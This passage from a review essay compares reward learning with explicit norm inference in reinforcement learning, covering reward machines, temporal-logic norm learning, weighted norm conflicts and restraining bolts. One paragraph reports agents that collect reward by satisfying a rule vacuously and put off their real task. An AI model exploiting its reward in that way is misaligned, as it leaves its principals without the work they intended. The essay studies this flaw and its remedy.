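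This supports the Tufts group's general claim that some tasks are beyond Markovian rewards, but it doesn't confirm their point about memory, because all the policies in these examples are stationary. The result also matters less for a robot that needs only one acceptable way to behave. If always going north is acceptable, a designer can easily write a reward for that. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

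Another of their results supports the Tufts case. For some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them, even if the environments share the same states and actions. Kasenberg had complained in his blog post that a learned reward is tied to one environment, and this theorem shows that for some tasks no choice of reward can avoid the problem.

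Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, come closer to the question of memory. They start from preferences over whole histories and assume the standard axioms of rational choice, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. These guarantee a utility u for each history, and the reward for a step t after a history h can then be the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

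A reward that can depend on the whole past always exists, though computing it may require remembering all of that past. A Markovian reward requires a further axiom. Roughly, adding the same step to the beginning of two possible futures must not reverse which is better. The three-state norms violate this axiom because going from s1 to s2 is better than going from s1 to s0 if the previous state was s0, but worse if it was s2. Bowling and colleagues note that enlarging the state can fix such failures.

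The standard axioms also exclude absolute priorities. Under the continuity axiom, a robot that prefers buying two items to buying one, and buying one to stealing, must accept some sufficiently small chance of stealing to get the second item. The lab's shopping robot accepts no such chance. No reward function, with or without memory, can match its preferences in every situation, although a large enough penalty can produce the same behaviour in a particular finite environment. This supports the Tufts design more directly than the three-state example does, because better memory would not remove this mismatch.

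Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markovian reward also cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, sensitivity to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does. Using several rewards at once helps in some cases. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some combination of Markovian rewards can pick out any set of deterministic stationary policies, which covers the robot that must keep to one direction. This does not help with the three-state norms, because no stationary policy obeys them.

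### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds a memory to the reward function. A reward machine has a finite number of nodes and moves between them when certain events happen. Its current node determines which reward function applies. In one example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts at a node that gives no reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second node, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward. The robot therefore gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office with coffee and nothing for reaching it without, although it ends up in the same place.

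The reward depends on the past if one looks only at the robot's surroundings, but it is Markovian over pairs of a state and a node. Ordinary reinforcement learning then works on the pairs. For the consent norm, three nodes are enough:

| Node | What earns 1 | The machine leaves when the person |
|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | Nothing | Gives or withdraws consent |
| Care wanted | Giving care | Withdraws consent |
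| Care not wanted | Withholding care | Gives consent |

Because the node follows the person's signals, a robot that gave care by mistake would lose reward for continuing.

Reward machines have finite memory, so they can express "after three warnings, leave" but not a rule that requires counting without limit, such as never doing more favours than one has received. LTL can't express that kind of rule either, so explicit norms written in LTL have no advantage for such rules.

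Reward machines let an agent follow norms about the past while maximising rewards, which supports Russell's side. They also support the Tufts side, because they add the kind of automaton that the Tufts group already used, and a person can read one that has a few well-named nodes. Someone still has to write the machine unless a program can learn it from behaviour.

### Learning what to remember

Several programs can now do this in small worlds. *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that infers a temporal-logic formula from an expert's behaviour, preferring simple formulas. It learns from both positive and negative examples and searches only formulas built from "always" and "eventually". The paper calls the method IRL but justifies it much as the Tufts group would, on the grounds that numerical rewards are hard to explain and make learning opaque. The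 method is effectively norm inference, and it supports the Tufts view of what a machine should learn.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) instead infer a reward machine. Their program proposes a reward machine, calculates how likely the expert's actions would be if the expert were noisily maximising its rewards, then makes random changes and gradually settles on one that explains the behaviour well. They tested it on three grid worlds. In one, a coffee machine dispensed strong coffee, worth 2 at the office, and another dispensed weak coffee, worth 1. The deliberately imperfect expert averaged 1.37 and the learner 2.0. In the other two worlds the learner equalled or beat the expert. Topper and colleagues had to tell the program how many nodes to use, which rewards were possible and which events to watch for, so it did not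 have to discover what mattered from scratch. They also cite earlier experiments in which IRL without a memory did badly on such tasks and often earned nothing, as the Tufts argument predicts.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a more direct method. If an expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. In the three-state example, the demonstrator takes a1 at s1 after coming from s0 and a2 after coming from s2, so the machine needs at least two nodes. The program collects such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest machine that fits them all. The method learns "moral splitting" from behaviour, but someone must still label the states with the relevant events.

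In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) removed that requirement, so the program also learns the labels. They proved that it never needs histories longer than the number of states times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed. For the three-state example with two nodes, the limit is 3 × 2² = 12 steps. In a 4 × 4 grid where a robot patrolled four rooms in order, the limit would be 256, but histories of nine steps were enough to recover the correct machine and labels. Those histories still yielded 414 million pairs on which the expert's behaviour differed. A version that chose which histories to examine cut the memory needed for the pairs from about 25 gigabytes to 0.15.

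So far, this answers the objection that designers cannot know in advance what a machine should remember only in principle. Shehab and colleagues assume that the program is given an accurate model of the environment and the exact probability that the expert will take each action after each history. They also assume that the expert behaves optimally, which Russell himself said people do not. They describe their framework as a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

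The program also recovers labels only up to renaming. In a warehouse task it correctly separated the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone from the other cells, but it could not name them. A person who wanted to know why the robot avoided four cells would have to work out what they had in common. Reward machines built from instructions have labels in words from the start. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a way to construct them from task descriptions in ordinary language, which is closer to the spoken instruction that the Tufts group hoped for than to learning from behaviour.

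## Whether explicit norms can be learned from behaviour

In 2017, before most of the reward-machine learners appeared, Kasenberg and Scheutz of the Tufts group wrote a program that learns temporal logic formulas from an agent's behaviour, a task the group later called norm inference. Like IRL, it uses recordings of behaviour and a model of the environment without rewards, but it looks for a formula instead of a reward function.

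### Scoring a candidate norm

The program has to judge how well a formula such as "the room is always clean" explains what an agent did. Asking whether the formula is true is too crude, because a room that is dirty for one step and a room that is dirty for ever both make it false. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead ask which time steps one would have to ignore for the formula to come out true. An ignored step t costs γᵗ, so later steps count for less, and the violation cost is the smallest total that works:

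Viol = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the ignored steps t

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the room is clean at step 0, dirty at step 1, clean at step 2, dirty at step 3 and clean from then on. Ignoring steps 1 and 3 makes "always clean" true, at a cost of 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. If the room stays dirty forever, making "always clean" true requires ignoring every step, at a cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A low cost alone is weak evidence for a formula, since "always true" has a cost of 0 whatever the agent does. The program therefore subtracts the expected cost of acting at random in the same environment, and a lower score is better. If random behaviour leaves the room dirty half the time, the expected cost for "always clean" is 5, and the formula scores 1.629 − 5 = −3.371. "Always true" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a formula that nothing can satisfy scores 10 − 10 = 0.

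For norms about the past, the program uses each candidate formula's automaton, which for the rent norm mainly tracks whether the tenant currently owes rent. The program then builds a "product" MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. At each step the automaton either updates as usual or skips the step, staying in the same state and adding a discounted penalty of 1. Finding the choices with the lowest total penalty is then an ordinary planning problem. Because a norm may still apply after a recording ends, the program assumes that the demonstrator behaves randomly after the last recorded step.

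Kasenberg and Scheutz built two versions of the score. The first uses only the states the demonstrator reached. The second infers a policy from the recorded actions and calculates that policy's expected violation cost, so the demonstrator gets credit for trying to comply even if the attempt fails.

The program also favours formulas with fewer symbols. It searches by genetic programming, starting with 100 formulas and swapping and altering parts of them over 50 generations. At the end it keeps every formula that no other beats on both score and length. A person then has to choose from this shortlist.

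### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

SlimChance, the first test, has a good state and a bad one. An agent can reach the good state only by trying, and each try succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator's norm was "always good", so it tried at every step, and it succeeded once across three ten-step recordings.

The version that used actions put the true norm on the shortlist in all 20 runs. The version that used only states did so in 2, and in the other 18 it returned "always false", a norm nobody can obey. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that the two formulas had about the same score. By their own definitions "always false" should score zero, so the similar scores probably come from the implementation. Even so, they are right that when success is rare, a learner has to look at what the agent was attempting.

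The twenty-out-of-twenty result is weaker than it sounds because the search had few short formulas to choose from. The researchers restricted it to formulas that begin with "always", and SlimChance has only one proposition, "good". The only two-symbol formulas are therefore the true norm, "always good", and the trivial "always true" and "always false". In five runs the shortlist also included "at every step, things are good now or will be at the next step". This formula is longer but fits better, scoring −0.94 against −0.46 for the true norm, so a designer who cared more about fit than brevity would have picked the wrong one.

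CleaningWorld has 77 states and five actions. A robot with a small battery has to vacuum a dirty room, and its norm is to keep vacuuming until the room is clean:

G ((X vacuum) U roomClean)

The recordings show the robot vacuuming twice, docking to recharge, and then vacuuming again. After ten steps, one unit of dirt is left. In all 20 runs, with either score, the program returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", and it never shortlisted the true norm. The search did find the true norm, but "always eventually clean" was shorter, with three symbols instead of five, and scored slightly better.

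Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may be better descriptions, because they are shorter and produce the same behaviour. That is fair in CleaningWorld, where vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt, but it would not be in a house where someone else might mop the floor. There, a robot told to keep the room clean could leave the job to that person, but a robot told to vacuum would still have to do it. The group had criticised learned rewards for being tied to one environment. A learned formula is easier to reuse in a new environment, but the recorded behaviour may not be enough to determine which formula to reuse. To address this, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest letting the learner pose new situations and ask the demonstrator to act in them.

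A CleaningWorld run took about nine hours with the action-based score, or roughly 6.6 seconds for each of some 5,000 formulas. The researchers call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also grant that a reward function could express both norms, and that IRL would probably have found that function faster. They meant the examples to show that norm inference is viable, and the examples show this for very small worlds.

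### Watching an agent that has no norms

In their 2018 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues offered a "normative wager". An observer often doesn't know whether an agent is following norms or maximising rewards. They argued that IRL can fail badly if the agent is following norms, whereas norm inference may do reasonably well in either case.

The researchers tested norm inference on a demonstrator without norms, in a 4 × 4 grid where each cell had a random reward. The demonstrator knew the rewards and planned accordingly, although 20 per cent of its moves went in a direction it had not chosen. Norm inference was given 30 recordings of 30 steps each and one proposition for each cell. A planner then followed every formula on the resulting shortlist. Over 50 such trials, the planner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator "in many cases".

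The result is real but modest. The evidence is a scatter plot with no average, it counts every formula on each shortlist, and there is no account of how an agent would choose one. The task may also suit short formulas. When each cell has a fixed reward, a good policy is mostly to reach one or two rewarding cells and stay nearby, which takes few symbols to describe.

The paper explains the result with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physical make-up, from what it was designed for, or, in the intentional stance, by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance can work even if the thing has neither. Kasenberg and colleagues see norm inference as a version of this stance, because the observer ascribes a norm to the demonstrator and uses it to predict behaviour, whether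 or not the demonstrator has one.

This is persuasive as an account of prediction, but IRL takes much the same stance when it ascribes desires. It is also awkward for accountability, because a robot that learned "always be in the corner" from the grid could cite that as its norm even though nobody had ever held it.

The case for explicit norms also requires norm inference to work on an agent that follows norms, including norms that depend on the past. The consent task was the obvious test, but Kasenberg and colleagues ran only IRL on it. They say that norm inference could find the consent norm "in principle" but would take a long time. That norm has 15 symbols when written out, while no formula in the 2017 results has more than five. The two 2017 worlds and the grid don't require a reward that depends on the past. The group argued that explicit norms can capture what Markovian rewards cannot,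 but none of these experiments shows norm inference learning such a norm.

### When norms conflict

People's norms often conflict, so a robot also has to know which ones to break. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) reuses the idea of ignoring time steps. Each norm has a weight, and the robot may suspend a norm at any step, but doing so adds that norm's weight, discounted as before, to a total. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total.

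Their example is another vacuum robot. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking to people who are already speaking 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting humans come to harm 40,000. A person wanders between two rooms, changing rooms with probability 0.125 at each step. With γ at 0.99, the robot makes these choices:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
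|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage it but will evaporate | Waits | 2.97 | Vacuums at once | 200 |
| Broken glass, and it cannot warn the person | Vacuums and is damaged | 200 | Ignores the glass for one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Interrupts, then leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuums and is damaged | 200 |

These are sensible choices, and anyone can check the reasoning. In the last row, the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, where 0.8 is the probability that the person is still on the phone when the robot arrives. The penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

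The robot's choice depends heavily on these numbers. If γ were 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be about 204, and the robot would damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. The weights also let the robot accept a small risk to a person to avoid certain damage to itself. It would accept a one-off injury risk below 0.5 per cent, because the penalty would be less than 200. The lab's later shopping robot ranks its norms strictly, so it makes no such trades.

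A weighted sum of violations is in effect a reward function over the product MDP, with a readable sentence attached to each weight. The method therefore departs less from reward learning than the group suggests, though the difference is useful. Its running time, like that of the lab's later planner, grows exponentially with the number of norms.

The lab also wrote a program to infer the weights from behaviour, which Kasenberg and Scheutz called inverse norm conflict resolution. The program takes a list of norms and some recordings of behaviour, and adjusts the weights until the best policy for those norms is as close as possible to the observed one (Kasenberg, 2018, *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*). This is close to IRL with the norms as features. Someone has to supply the norms, because norm inference at that stage produced alternatives from which a designer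 should pick one. Kasenberg left to future work the problem of learning a whole set of norms together with their weights.

### Slow search and ready-made propositions

The Alignment Newsletter brought the 2018 paper to AI safety researchers in late 2019. Asya, who summarised it, liked the paper but doubted that norm inference would be practical without a lot of computing power, since searching all possible propositions is extremely slow. Kasenberg and colleagues had already conceded this and called efficient inference an open problem. Faster computers provide only limited help, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with formula length.

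Norm inference also depends on propositions that somebody has to provide. A program cannot learn the consent norm unless its states already record "consent given" and "consent withdrawn". Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but reply that IRL needs ready-made features too.

The reply gives neither method an advantage, but the group needs to show that its own method is better. The group had argued that designers cannot foresee which facts about the past will matter morally. Norm inference spares designers from deciding what to remember, but they still have to foresee which events matter while they are happening.

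### Whether a formula is a norm

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who ran the newsletter, raised a more basic objection there. He usually thinks of norms as belonging to groups and constraining what an agent may do, often by prohibiting something. A norm against littering, for example, leaves you free to do almost anything else. The formulas in the 2018 paper, by contrast, define the best policy for a single agent. Shah would describe the method as IRL with rewards that depend on history and a strong bias towards logical rewards. He read the paper as a proposal for better IRL algorithms, "not as a denouncement of IRL-the-paradigm".

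Shah is right about the inference program. It searches for one formula that accounts for everything the demonstrator does, and "the room is always clean" is a goal. His criticism fits the planner less well, because most of the vacuum robot's norms are prohibitions, and Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that a separate program can pursue rewards among the actions the norms allow. So the lab's robots could obey norms in Shah's sense, but the inference program didn't search for them.

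The missing group matters for learning norms as well as for defining them, because people learn norms partly by watching how others react to a breach. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compares models of how people infer norms with human judgements. When people saw someone litter, they thought a norm against littering less likely to exist. When they then saw someone else enforce the norm, they thought it more likely again. A learner that made such inferences would have a better chance of detecting a norm against shoplifting in ShopWorld, provided it also saw the shopkeeper chase the shoplifters. The 2017 program allows for several demonstrators but assumes that they all share the same objectives, so it cannot represent a shopkeeper who objects to the shoplifting.

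### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Logicians have also criticised LTL because it can describe what happens but has no operators for what ought to happen. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that formalising a legal scenario in LTL, with obligations treated as always true and permissions as eventually true, leads to a paradox. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the paradox shows only that the translation is bad. For the same example, they wrote standard LTL formulas that distinguish the sequences of events that comply with the norms from those that don't.

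That reply is correct, but it assumes that a person has already worked out what complies. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses traffic rules to show why this is hard. A driver may not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. Applying these rules requires knowing that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the prohibition, and what counts as safe. Someone could write all this as one formula, but could easily make a mistake, and a reader could no longer tell the rule from the exception. Neufeld considers LTL ideal for simple safety constraints but less suited to law or ethics. Neufeld also notes that the Tufts work on conflicts covers only weighted norms that prescribe behaviour. Kasenberg had acknowledged in 2018 that LTL was not sufficient for complex reasoning about duties.

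This objection matters because the group wanted norms that people could read and correct, and a formula that sorts behaviour correctly but does not make its exceptions clear is only slightly easier to challenge than a table of rewards.

Neufeld's own system gives the rules to a theorem prover for a logic with obligations, permissions and exceptions, and penalises a learning agent whenever the prover determines that the agent's action is forbidden. In a version of Pac-Man, the rules required the player to be "benevolent" and defined the term. The agent learned to behave like an agent that had been directly forbidden to eat ghosts.

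Later work at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) returned to temporal logic and tried to repair its weaknesses. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) builds on the "restraining bolt", a method that originally gave an agent extra reward for satisfying a temporal formula. Their AIhub article, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), illustrates the problem with the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop". The rule is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so the agent collects rewards for doing nothing and may put off its real task. The Vienna group had shown that in some scenarios an agent will either ignore the norms or procrastinate, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

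The remedy is to punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. The Tufts violation cost already worked this way, since a norm that is satisfied because it doesn't apply adds nothing to it. The 2025 paper adds a ranking of norms and an algorithm that calculates how large each punishment must be. An agent that learns optimal behaviour is then guaranteed to break norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked norms taking priority. Designers can also switch norms on and off.

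The researchers tested this in a grid where an agent gathered resources. One norm told it to avoid dangerous areas, and a higher-ranked one told it to reach a market by a deadline. The agent crossed a dangerous area once, because that was the only way to leave its starting position. It then avoided a second crossing, even though it could have collected more resources by making it. This method handles conflicts between norms better than hand-picked weights do, but its guarantee depends on the agent learning optimal behaviour. People also wrote the norms in this test. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since extended restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning for environments too large for the earlier methods.

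### Faster ways to learn rules

Progress on inferring rules from behaviour has come mostly from restricting the kinds of LTL formula to be learned. Kasenberg and colleagues already cited a more efficient program from 2017, but it could learn only rules that can be checked within a fixed number of steps. It could not learn a rule such as "the room is always eventually clean".

Baert and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, learn constraints, which are nearer to what Shah meant by a norm. Their method turns observed behaviour into a short logic program that specifies what the agent must not do. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. A second agent that started with the learned rules trained faster and broke no social norms during or after exploration. They also report that the rules are easier to interpret and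 transfer to similar environments. The method is a form of IRL, yet it delivers the benefits the Tufts group had promised.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay have the strongest recent results on learning rules that depend on the past. Their reward-machine learners come with proofs that the 2017 program lacked.

Other researchers let people state the norms. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), an agent keeps track of what a person has said is required, allowed or forbidden, and proofs establish what it will conclude when those statements conflict. A later prohibition overrides an earlier obligation or permission that falls under it, and a later obligation or permission can override an earlier prohibition. The agent doesn't have to search through thousands of formulas, because the person has already stated the norm.
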